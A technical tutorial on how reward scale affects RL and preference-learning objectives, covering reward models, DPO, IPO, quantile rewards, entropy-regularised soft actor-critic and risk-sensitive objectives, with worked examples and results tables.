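If a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores raises the probability it gives to every recorded choice, so the training loss falls even though no ranking has changed. The loss then has no minimum, and the scores can keep spreading apart as long as training continues.

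Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, limits this growth. The last layer of a typical reward model is linear, so shrinking its weights shrinks every score difference in proportion. In a simple example, ten comparisons all favor the same response, and d is the fitted score difference. The loss is 10 ln(1 + exp(-d)) plus a penalty of k d²/2. The best d is 2.13 when k is 0.5 and 3.91 when k is 0.05. The ranking is the same, but at a beta of 0.5 the best policy multiplies the preferred response's odds by about 70 in the first case and 2,500 in the second. Stopping training early has a similar effect because the scores have less time to spread. In a real network, both techniques may also change some rankings.

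A reward model's scores can rise without growing in scale, since an increase shared by all the responses to a prompt is only a harmless shift. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports "reward inflation" in a model trained on a public set of human preferences. The model's scores rose noticeably with prolonged training, but the difference between chosen and rejected responses barely changed, and test performance did not improve after the first pass through the data.

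Calibration tests can detect a wrong scale by checking whether responses that the model favors with 80% probability win 80% of the time. Accuracy tests cannot, because multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change the model's choices. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested the calibration of reward models from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. Models with good calibration tended to be accurate too, but the correlation was imperfect, so a high place on the leaderboard does not guarantee a sensible scale.

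*PEBS* (2026) gives some evidence that the difference matters in training. Its method corrects for differences in how raters use a rating scale, without changing the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. In a test with a seven-billion-parameter policy, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1.0, while the corrected one did not. The gap in reward from a separate judge was 2.16, and its confidence interval excluded zero. The test covered only one policy and one reward model.

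### When one response always wins

Log-odds grow without limit as a win rate approaches 1. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, the table shows the fitted reward difference and the probability that the best policy still gives to the less preferred response.

| Win rate | Odds | Fitted difference | Loser's probability, beta = 1 | Loser's probability, beta = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
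| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.100 | 0.392 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 0.285 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0 | 0 |

Raising the win rate from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40 points of reward, whereas an equal increase from 0.50 to 0.59 adds only 0.36. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) question whether near-certain preferences should count for so much. They then consider the last row, where one response always wins. The Bradley–Terry model can match such data only with an infinite difference in reward. Dividing that difference by any finite beta leaves it infinite, so the best policy never produces the losing response, even if the reference model produces it almost every time.

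Small samples of preferences are often unanimous, even though real preferences rarely are. A response that people prefer 80% of the time wins three comparisons out of three 51% of the time. If the data contain only one comparison for a pair, the observed win rate is always 0 or 1. A policy that fits such data perfectly gives the losing responses zero probability at every beta.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that training with a reward model usually works because reward models underfit. Regularization keeps the scores finite, which lets the KL penalty constrain the policy. On this account, weight decay or early stopping during reward-model training helps keep the policy near the reference model, and a developer who improves the reward model's fit may weaken the KL penalty's effect without changing beta.

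### DPO's implicit reward

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced for training a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They take the exponential tilt, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and solve it for the reward:

R(y) = beta × ln[pi(y)/pi_ref(y)] + beta × ln Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. What remains, beta × ln[pi(y)/pi_ref(y)], is the implicit reward. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, and putting the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, gives the DPO loss:

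-ln sigma(beta × ln[pi(y_w)/pi_ref(y_w)] - beta × ln[pi(y_l)/pi_ref(y_l)]).

DPO's implicit reward is in log-odds, like any Bradley–Terry reward. If people prefer one response 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 2.20, whatever the value of beta. The policy's log-ratios must therefore differ by 2.20/beta. At a beta of 1, the policy multiplies the preferred response's odds over the other by 9, and at 0.1 it multiplies them by 9^10. DPO has no separate scores to rescale, so a developer who wants the effect of doubling the reward has to halve beta.

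DPO also lacks the protection that an underfitted reward model provides. It weights each pair's gradient by sigma(implicit reward of y_l minus implicit reward of y_w), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. This weight is 0.1 when the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 2.20, and 0.001 when it is higher by 6.91. The weight never reaches zero, so if every recorded comparison favors the same response, training keeps widening the gap, but ever more slowly. In practice, the distance from the reference model then depends on when training stops.

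Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three possible responses and one comparison per pair. The first response beat both others, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on the first response at every beta they tried. The result confirms the mathematics, but a toy problem with three adjustable numbers doesn't show how often the failure occurs in language models.

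### IPO: winning probability as the reward

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. IPO uses the preference probability instead of the log-odds. The reward of a response is the probability that people prefer it to a response drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. Because this reward lies between 0 and 1, the best policy can multiply one response's odds against another's by at most exp(1/beta).

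With two responses drawn equally often, the difference in reward is the win rate minus 0.5, which gives 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and 0.5 for the win rates in the table. If the first response always wins and the reference model gives each a probability of one half, the best policy gives the winner a probability of sigma(0.5/beta). That is 0.52 when beta is 5, 0.62 when it is 1 and 0.993 when it is 0.1. DPO's optimal policy gives the winner a probability of 1 at all three betas.

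IPO needs no reward model either. For each recorded comparison, it computes the log-ratio ln(pi/pi_ref) of both responses and subtracts the rejected response's from the preferred one's. The loss is the squared distance between this difference and a target of 1/(2 beta). At a beta of 0.1 the target is 5, and a policy that overshoots it is penalized. In the three-response experiment, IPO stayed close to the reference model when beta was large.

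The IPO reward is bounded, but it depends on rater noise. Suppose two responses are sampled with equal probability. If raters become more careful and the rate at which they prefer one response to the other rises from 73% to 88%, the difference in reward rises from 0.23 to 0.38.

The reward's scale also depends on which responses people were asked to compare. If three responses have true Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and are drawn for comparison with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the third response's IPO reward exceeds the second's by 0.182. Reversing the probabilities raises that difference to 0.223, which changes the odds between those two responses as much as a 22% increase in reward scale would. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that drawing better responses more often makes the learned policy more concentrated. It also shows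 that for any fixed way of drawing responses, some set of preferences leads IPO to rank the responses wrongly, although this cannot happen if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

A related method keeps the reward model but bounds its output. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares each new response with several reference responses, passes each difference in score through the sigmoid and averages the results. The reward is the average probability, according to the reward model, that the new response beats a reference response. Doubling the model's scores still changes this reward, except where the probability is already close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

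### Quantiles and win rates

A reward that uses only the order of the scores is fully independent of their scale. One such reward is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower than the given response, with ties counting as half. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls this the calibrated reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, which introduced QRPO, uses almost the same quantity but counts ties in full.

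In the running example, the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the win-rate rewards are 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95. These rewards are the same whether the scores are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 10 and 20, or 0, 1 and 1,000. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves them unchanged, including nonlinear ones such as the exponential. At a beta of 1, the best policy therefore always has probabilities of 0.475, 0.373 and 0.152.

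When there are many possible responses and ties are rare, the reference model's own win-rate rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for every prompt and every reward model. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the best policy's win rate and KL divergence then depend only on beta. The exact values follow from the exponential tilt:

| Beta | Win rate against the reference model | KL divergence, nats |
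|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 1.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 3.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 5.91 |

When beta is small, the win rate is about 1 - beta and the divergence is about ln(1/beta) - 1. A developer can therefore choose beta before seeing any scores.

QRPO uses the same fact to simplify training. The total Z in the exponential tilt is normally hard to estimate because rare high scores dominate it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* calculates that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples for scores that follow a standard normal distribution, at a beta of 0.1. When rewards are evenly spread, Z is exactly beta × (exp(1/beta) - 1). QRPO can then calculate each response's log-ratio under the best policy and train toward it, one response at a time. A response should become more likely only if its quantile is above beta × ln Z, which is 0.77 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.95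 at 0.01.

The quantiles are estimates. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 reference responses for each prompt, and their error bound implies that all the estimates for a prompt are within 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability. The QRPO experiments used between 1 and 20. With three reference responses, an estimated quantile can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so many responses of different quality get the same reward.

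Even perfect quantiles discard information about how much better one response is than another. Suppose the reference model's answers to one prompt differ by a hundredth of a point and its answers to another differ by ten points. Both prompts get the same spread of quantiles, and at a beta of 0.1 the policy moves 1.30 nats on each. With the raw scores, the policy would barely move on the first prompt. If the differences on that prompt are only errors in the reward model, the quantile method still trains on them as strongly as on the ten-point differences. Quantiles also become less informative as the policy improves, because eventually nearly every response scores higher than the reference model's. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* suggests replacing the reference model from time to time.

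### Comparative experiments

Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts, using a reward model trained on a public helpfulness dataset. The scores varied in scale from prompt to prompt, and the relation between score and rank differed considerably. They then compared policies trained with win-rate rewards to policies trained on the raw scores, with IPO, and with two methods that imitate picking the best of several samples. At a given KL divergence, win-rate rewards gave the highest win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched the best alternatives on summarization.

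Those results come from counting wins, which the method also maximizes, so they cannot show whether losing the margins did harm. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* compared QRPO with DPO, its variant SimPO, and REBEL, which trains on the raw difference between two responses' scores. Each method had 225 training runs across two models and two datasets. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that also counts wins, were as follows.

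| Model and dataset | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |

QRPO came first or shared first place each time, but its lead over SimPO was never more than three points.

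A programming test is more informative about margins, because it is scored by the average share of test cases that a program passes. QRPO reached 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 20.9% for the starting model. REBEL was the only one of the three methods that used the size of the margins, and it did not benefit from doing so. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantiles, since QRPO also learns from single responses while REBEL needs pairs.

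Reducing scores to a choice between two responses may also make a policy favor long answers. The reward model in the chat experiments was designed not to favor them. The Llama policies trained with QRPO and REBEL, which use its scores, showed no clear preference for length. Those trained with DPO and SimPO clearly preferred longer answers, although the same reward model had chosen the winner of every pair.

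## Entropy bonuses: reward scale as inverse temperature

A robot learning to walk from scratch has no reference model to stay near. Developers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the robot for acting randomly, to keep it from settling too early on one way of moving. The temperature, alpha, is the reward per nat of entropy.

For a single decision, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty for departing from the uniform policy, because the entropy of a policy over n available actions equals ln n minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy. Since ln n is constant, the best policy is an exponential tilt of the uniform policy, and a larger reward scale tilts it further. Over a sequence of decisions, however, ln n can differ between the states the agent might reach. Reward scale then affects which states the agent visits as well as how randomly it acts.

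### The soft Bellman equations

The maximum-entropy objective adds the bonus at every step:

J(pi) = E[sum over t of gamma^t × (r_t + alpha × H(pi in state s_t))],

where H is the entropy of the policy's choice in that state. To find the best policy, we need a soft Q-value, which counts the reward for an action, all later rewards and all later entropy bonuses. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space*, give the solution for a finite set of actions:

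Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma × E[V(next state)]

V(s) = alpha × ln(sum over a of exp(Q(s, a)/alpha))

pi(a in s) = exp(Q(s, a)/alpha) / (sum over a' of exp(Q(s, a')/alpha))

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations. In an ordinary Bellman equation, a state's value is its largest Q-value. In the soft version, the value is a softened maximum, which exceeds the largest Q-value by up to alpha × ln n for a state with n actions. If a state has two actions, each with a Q-value of 1, its value is 1.69 when alpha is 1. As alpha approaches zero, the soft equations reduce to the ordinary ones.

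The policy formula is the exponential tilt again, with Q in place of the reward, alpha in place of beta and equal reference probabilities for all actions.

Multiplying every reward and alpha by c leaves the best policy unchanged. If Q and V solved the old equations, cQ and cV solve the new ones, and the policy depends only on Q/alpha. Multiplying only the rewards by c therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing alpha by c. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) notes that, unlike in conventional reinforcement learning, a change in reward scale needs a compensating change in temperature.

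### A choice between reward and future options

Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2. Going left leads to a state with ten actions, and going right leads to a state with only one. Each of these later actions earns nothing and ends the episode. There is no discounting, and alpha is 1.

The left-hand state has a soft value of ln 10, about 2.30, because the agent can choose evenly among ten actions. The right-hand state has a value of 0. Multiplying the rewards by c gives soft Q-values of c + ln 10 for left and 2c for right, so the probability of going left is 10/(10 + e^c).

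| Scale c | Soft Q-value, left | Soft Q-value, right | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3.30 | 2.00 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 7.30 | 10.00 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 12.30 | 20.00 | under 0.001 |

The preference switches at c = ln 10. Below that scale, the best policy usually takes the branch with the lower reward. In a single decision with an entropy bonus, by contrast, an action with a higher reward is always more likely than one with a lower reward.

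The switch occurs because the soft Q-values include future entropy. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (Liu, Gu and Liu, 2020) notes that standard policy-gradient methods put the bonus in the policy update but leave it out of the value estimates. In the example, such a method would go left with probability 1/(1 + e^c), which is 0.27 at the original scale and below one half at every scale. Reward scale would still control how random the choice is, but the ten later actions would no longer attract the agent.

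### Entropy as a payment for each step

An agent that collects an entropy bonus at every step can earn more by making the episode longer. Mohammadpour and colleagues illustrate this with a state that has one exit and n loops back to itself, where every move earns reward r. Without discounting, the best policy exits with probability 1 - n × exp(r/alpha) at each visit.

With r = -1 and alpha = 1, this probability is 0.63 for one loop and 0.26 for two. With three loops the formula gives a negative number, because the problem no longer has a finite solution. Choosing evenly among the three loops adds an entropy bonus of ln 3, or 1.10, which outweighs the reward of -1, so the agent can keep increasing its total return by looping forever. Doubling the rewards changes the reward for each loop to -2, and the exit probability with three loops becomes 0.59.

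Mohammadpour and colleagues also tested a grid in which the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the far corner. In d dimensions the agent has 2d possible moves, so at their temperature of 0.4 the largest possible entropy bonus per step is 0.4 × ln(2d). This is 0.99 in six dimensions and 1.06 in seven, so the bonus can exceed the step penalty only above six dimensions. The time to reach the corner also became very large above six dimensions.

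Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) call this effect reward inflation in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* and study it in soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate soft Q-values. Their simplest task is a chain of five positions. The agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the last position, which ends the episode. A policy that chooses its actions with equal probability has an entropy of about 0.7 nats, worth 0.14 per step at a temperature of 0.2. Each extra step therefore brings a net gain of 0.09, and with the temperature fixed, the algorithm hardly learned to finish. Multiplying the rewards by 3 would raise the penalty to 0.15 per step, more than the 0.14 bonus.

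A simulated two-legged walker showed a stranger version of the same behavior. After about a million training steps it started doing the splits, which prolonged the episode by preventing a fall but also stopped it from moving forward. It was still struggling to recover at two million steps, when the bonus had become very small.

The entropy bonus can also be negative. Many robots choose actions from a continuous range, where entropy is calculated from probability density. A uniform choice over a range of width w has an entropy of ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1. A negative bonus penalizes each step and so favors ending the episode early. In endless tasks, a constant bonus, whether positive or negative, does not affect the best policy, for the reason given earlier for constant shifts. Yu and colleagues confirmed that soft actor-critic solved an endless version of the chain.

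One remedy subtracts a running average from the entropy bonus, and another removes the bonus from the value estimates but keeps it in the policy update. In tests, both worked on the chain and on the ordinary walking task. On a harder walking task with obstacles, removing the bonus worked better than subtracting the average, which suggests that the extra reward at each step was only part of the problem. On four standard locomotion tasks, the unmodified bonus performed about as well as either remedy, so the harm depends on the task.

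### Reward scale as a setting to tune

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, multiplied every reward by 1/alpha instead of keeping the temperature alpha as a separate setting, so users controlled the policy's randomness through the reward scale. The paper varied this scale on Ant-v1, a simulated four-legged robot. When the scale was too small, the policy stayed nearly uniform and made little use of the reward. When it was too large, the agent learned quickly at first but then became nearly deterministic and got stuck on poor solutions.

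The paper called reward scale the only hyperparameter that required tuning and used scales of 5, 10 or 20 depending on the task. Its results match the theory but don't isolate the effect of temperature, because reward scale also affects how the networks train.

Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a much wider spread in the reward scales that worked. They tested a range of scales on three standard benchmarks and on a simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. Training worked well on all three benchmarks at scales of about 1 to 10, but the Minitaur needed a scale roughly a hundred times larger. Researchers who had tested only the benchmarks could easily have concluded that one setting suits most robots.

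The units of the reward are a likely reason for the difference. The physical Minitaur's reward was mainly the distance it moved in each control step, in meters. It eventually walked at 0.32 meters per second with 50 control steps per second, or about 0.006 per step before penalties. An entropy bonus with a temperature near 1 would easily outweigh that.

### Automatic temperature tuning

Finding the right scale by trial and error is expensive on a physical robot, which can break when it falls. Haarnoja and colleagues instead let the user choose a target entropy and adjusted the temperature during training to reach it. The objective is then to

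maximize the expected return, subject to average entropy ≥ target.

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current temperature and updating the temperature:

new alpha = alpha - learning rate × (current entropy - target).

Alpha falls when the policy is more random than the target, which gives the reward more weight, and rises when the policy is less random. In practice, the program adjusts ln alpha, which keeps alpha positive. Because the target applies to the average over states, the policy can act predictably where one action is clearly best and more randomly elsewhere.

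Adjusting alpha to meet an entropy target removes the dependence on reward scale in the same way as a KL budget. Suppose a policy makes a single choice among three actions with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With an entropy target of 0.83 nats, alpha is 1 and the actions have probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the rewards are 0, 10 and 20, alpha settles at 10 and the probabilities are the same.

Reward scale still matters while alpha is settling. According to Yu and colleagues, the official implementation starts alpha at 1, with a suggested learning rate of 0.0003. With the Adam optimizer, each update changes ln alpha by roughly 0.0003, so a tenfold correction to alpha takes around 7,700 updates. Meanwhile, the agent may learn habits that are hard to undo, as the walker did when it learned the splits. Starting alpha at 0.1 helped soft actor-critic on that task but hurt some of the modified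 versions on other tasks, apparently because they explored too little.

With automatic tuning, Haarnoja and colleagues used the same settings for the benchmarks and the simulated Minitaur. The algorithm performed about as well as or better than the original, which had its reward scale tuned separately for each task. The physical Minitaur learned to walk in about two hours, over roughly 400 attempts.

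Automatic tuning does not remove the per-step entropy bonus. In the constrained problem, the bonus at each step is alpha × (entropy - target), which averages zero once the policy meets the target. The usual algorithm drops the constant alpha × target. Omitting it is harmless only if the agent cannot change the episode's length. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) in effect restores the constant by shifting the entropy reward so that it is zero when entropy equals the target.

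### Choosing the target

Haarnoja and colleagues set the entropy target at -1 nat per action dimension, so the target was -6 for a simulated cheetah with six joints to control and -17 for a humanoid with 17. In their tests, a wide range of targets worked well, and the range was essentially the same for every robot. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this rule as the default.

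The rule depends on the units of the action, though not on those of the reward. A uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.37 has an entropy of -1. If actions run from -1 to 1, that interval covers 18% of the range. In units where the same actions run from -10 to 10, it covers only 1.8%, so the same target requires a much more precise policy.

Small action units can make the entropy target impossible to reach. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of an action limited to between -0.005 and 0.005, for which even a uniformly random policy has an entropy of only ln 0.01, or about -4.6. No policy can reach a target of -1, so alpha grows without limit and the entropy bonus outweighs the reward. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, shrinking the action range this way led to very high temperatures, and the agents failed to learn.

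Their alternative places the target 77% of the way from the entropy of a nearly deterministic policy to that of a completely random one. For actions between -1 and 1, this gives about -1.06, close to the usual rule's -1. For actions between -0.1 and 0.1, it gives -2.83, which a policy can reach, unlike -1. The correction is incomplete because they define "nearly deterministic" as a uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.001 whatever the units, so a change of units moves the target only 77% as far as it should.

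When the actions are a finite list, a common entropy target is a fixed share of the maximum entropy, ln n. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) found that a share of 0.5 worked in standard environments but failed in a shooting task with 300 actions. In that task, a share of 0.5 is 2.85 nats, the entropy of choosing evenly among about 17 actions. Shooting a target left the agent with fewer good actions to choose from, so the entropy bonus discouraged it from making progress. The task needed a share of 0.1 or 0.2, which is like choosing evenly among about two or three actions.

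*SCQ* (2026) derives its entropy target from a chosen standard deviation of 0.1 for the actions, which is easier to interpret than a value in nats. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target during training so that the policy becomes less random.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, object to controlling entropy one step at a time. They instead set a budget for the discounted total entropy over a whole run, which lets the agent act more randomly in the states where randomness is most useful. Their method, DSAC-E, also learns separate Q-values for reward and entropy, so that changes in alpha do not disturb the value estimates. They compared it with DSAC-T, an existing variant of soft actor-critic, on a simulated humanoid. The table shows average returns over five runs, with the usual entropy target of -17 multiplied by different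 factors and the total budget scaled to match.

| Method | × 1 | × 10 | × 20 | × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSAC-T, target for each step | 10,829 | 11,079 | 11,455 | 11,182 |
| DSAC-E, budget for the whole run | 11,382 | 12,118 | 12,542 | 11,747 |

The step-by-step method's results varied by only about 6% over this range, even though a target of -340 would make the policy almost deterministic. This agrees with the earlier finding that the target needs little tuning. The whole-run budget gave higher returns at every setting but was somewhat more sensitive to it. Zhan and colleagues used a factor of 20 for the humanoid and a two-legged walker, which fall easily when they act randomly, and a factor of 1 for the other six tasks.

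## Risk-sensitive objectives: which ones react to scale

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus are added to the expected return. A risk-sensitive objective instead replaces it with a measure that also depends on how much the return varies from run to run. An agent that maximizes the expected return is indifferent between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. A risk-averse agent takes the sure 1, and a risk-seeking agent takes the gamble. Under some of these objectives, rescaling the reward can change the agent's choice even without a penalty or bonus.

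### Exponential utility and the entropic risk measure

One way to express risk aversion is to pass the return through a curved utility function before averaging. Exponential utility uses

u(x) = (1 - exp(-lambda x)) / lambda,

where lambda is the risk aversion. When lambda is positive, the curve flattens as x grows, so an extra point of return adds less utility when the return is already high. Converting the average utility back into units of return gives the certainty equivalent, the sure return that the agent would accept in place of the gamble. For exponential utility, this is the entropic risk measure:

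rho(X) = -(1/lambda) ln E[exp(-lambda X)].

As lambda approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary expected return. A negative lambda describes a risk-seeking agent. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* that researchers use different sign conventions. Several of the papers below use the opposite one.

Replacing X with cX + b gives

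rho(cX + b) = c × {-(1/(c lambda)) ln E[exp(-c lambda X)]} + b.

The expression in braces is the entropic risk measure of the original return with a risk aversion of c × lambda. The c in front and the b at the end affect every policy alike. Multiplying the rewards by c therefore has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying lambda by c, and a constant shift has no effect.

For example, suppose an agent with lambda = 1 chooses between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. The gamble has a mean of 1.5 but a certainty equivalent of -ln(0.5 + 0.5 exp(-3)), or about 0.64, so the agent takes the sure reward. If all the rewards are divided by ten, the gamble's certainty equivalent is about 0.139 and the sure reward is 0.1, so the agent takes the gamble. The agent's choice changes when the rewards are about 0.48 times their original size.

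*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) gives an approximation that makes the reason easier to see. For small lambda, the entropic risk measure is roughly the mean minus lambda/2 times the variance. Dividing the payoffs by 10 divides the mean by 10 but the variance by 100, so risk matters less.

*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) derives how much stock such an agent should hold. If the price change in each period follows a normal distribution with mean mu and standard deviation sigma, the best holding is mu/(lambda × sigma²) shares. With lambda = 1, a mean gain of 1 dollar and a standard deviation of 5 dollars, that is 0.04 shares. Recording the same prices in cents while leaving lambda at 1 reduces the holding to 0.0004 shares.

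This is consistent with the rule that positive affine transformations of a utility function leave preferences unchanged, because that rule concerns changes to u, not to its input. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the return is the utility, so rescaling it is harmless. Here the return is the input to a curved utility function, so rescaling it moves the agent to a different part of the curve.

### Sorting the objectives

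Scaling and shifting the return can change how a risk measure ranks policies, depending on the measure. If rho(cX) = c rho(X) and rho(X + b) = rho(X) + b, then rho(cX + b) = c rho(X) + b, and the ranking stays the same for the same reason as with the expected return.

Quantiles meet both conditions. The 10% quantile is the return that the worst 10% of runs fall below, and it scales with the returns. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10% level, which is the average return over those runs, behaves the same way, as does the mean minus k times the standard deviation.

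The mean minus k times the variance does react to scale. Multiplying rewards by c turns it into c × [mean - kc × variance], so the effective coefficient on the variance is kc.

Logarithmic utility has the opposite pattern. Since ln(cX) = ln c + ln X, scaling adds the same constant to every policy's score and leaves the ranking unchanged, but shifting can change it. The gamble in the earlier example can pay zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so we compare two positive shifts. Adding 0.5 to every payoff makes the sure payment 1.5 and the gamble's payoffs 0.5 or 3.5, with a certainty equivalent of about 1.32, so the sure payment is preferred. Adding 2 instead makes the sure payment 3 and the gamble's certainty equivalent about 3.16, so the gamble is preferred.

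An objective with a fixed target can be sensitive to both scaling and shifting the payoffs. Suppose the agent maximizes the probability of a return of at least 2. It prefers the original gamble, which reaches 2 half the time, to the sure payoff of 1, which never does. If we double all the payoffs or add 1 to them, the sure payoff becomes 2 and always reaches the target, so the agent prefers it instead.

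| Objective | Multiplying returns by c | Adding b to returns | Change that restores the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | No effect | No effect | None needed |
| CVaR at a fixed level | No effect | No effect | None needed |
| Quantile at a fixed level | No effect | No effect | None needed |
| Mean - k × standard deviation | No effect | No effect | None needed |
| Mean - k × variance | Multiplies k by c | No effect | Divide k by c |
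| Entropic risk measure | Multiplies lambda by c | No effect | Divide lambda by c |
| Logarithmic utility | No effect | Can change the ranking | Subtract b before taking the logarithm |
| Probability of reaching a target T | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking | Replace T with cT + b |

The shift column assumes that every return changes by the same b. As with the expected return, adding a constant at every step breaks this assumption if the agent can change the episode's length.

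A scale-invariant objective can still rank returns badly. With k = 2, the mean minus k standard deviations gives the gamble on 0 or 3 a score of 1.5 - 3 = -1.5, so the agent prefers a certain 0, even though the gamble never returns less than 0. This cannot happen with the entropic risk measure, because a return that is always at least as high as another never scores lower.

The entropic measure also has a practical advantage, because evaluating a gamble in stages gives the same result as evaluating it all at once. Udovichenko and colleagues note that this makes it possible to derive Bellman equations. A designer may also want sensitivity to scale, since a person who would happily bet one dollar may refuse the same bet at 100,000 dollars. But lambda is then measured in inverse units of reward, so a value taken from one task means little in another.

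### Discounting changes the risk aversion

Discounting rescales a reward t steps away by gamma^t. If the entropic risk measure applies to the total discounted return, the agent's effective risk aversion toward a gamble t steps away is therefore only lambda × gamma^t.

Suppose an agent with lambda = 1 and gamma = 0.9 will face a choice between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. If the choice comes six steps from now, the effective risk aversion is 0.53 and the best plan is to take the sure reward. If it comes seven steps from now, the effective risk aversion is 0.478, just below the switching point of 0.481, and the best plan is to gamble. But if the agent reached the seventh step and redid the calculation with lambda = 1, it would take the sure reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives this inconsistency,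 and the time-dependent policies it leads to, as reasons for using a different formulation.

That formulation, which goes back to work by Porteus in 1975, applies the risk measure afresh at each step:

V(state) = reward + gamma × rho(V(next state)).

The risk aversion is now lambda at every step, so the agent in the example takes the sure payment however far away the choice is. Multiplying all rewards by c still has the same effect as multiplying lambda by c. Thoppe and colleagues equate the solution of their recursion with the exponential utility of the total discounted return, but the two generally differ, because the recursion averages before raising to the power gamma and the exponential utility averages afterward.

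Their example shows how strongly lambda can affect the choice of action. A safe action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of trapping the agent in a state where the reward is -10 per step forever, which is a discounted loss of 100 when gamma is 0.9. An agent that maximizes expected return prefers the risky action, whose expected return is 0.917, to the safe one, whose expected return is 0.826. With lambda at 0.1, the risky action is worth -47.59 and the safe one 0. Dividing every reward by 100 while keeping lambda at 0.1 would make the risky action the better one again.

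### Large exponents

Training a risk-averse or risk-seeking agent often requires estimating exp(-lambda × return), which quickly becomes too large or too small for a computer to represent. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic overflows at about e^89, so with lambda = -1 it overflows when the return reaches about 89. If the rewards are ten times larger, it overflows at a return of about 8.9 in the original units.

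Granados and Pacheco trained networks to predict the exponential directly on CartPole, a simple simulated pole-balancing task. Predictions and gradients were almost zero in the risk-averse settings and orders of magnitude larger than in ordinary training in the risk-seeking ones. Only one of four settings led to an optimal policy. They then had the network predict the logarithm of the exponential, and normalized and clipped the part of the gradient that can still explode. With these changes, all four settings worked. Nothing in CartPole depends on chance, so this tested only numerical stability. They report that the full algorithm also learned risk-sensitive behavior in simulated robot tasks with added hazards.

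Udovichenko and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training loss, the squared error between two exponentials. For small errors, it equals the ordinary squared error times exp(-2 lambda V), where V is the predicted value. With lambda = 1, adding 10 to every value makes the loss about 485 million times smaller, although the best policy stays the same.

They recommend the Itakura–Saito loss, which earlier researchers used in audio processing. Writing d for the prediction minus its target, the loss is the average of

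[exp(lambda d) - lambda d - 1] / lambda².

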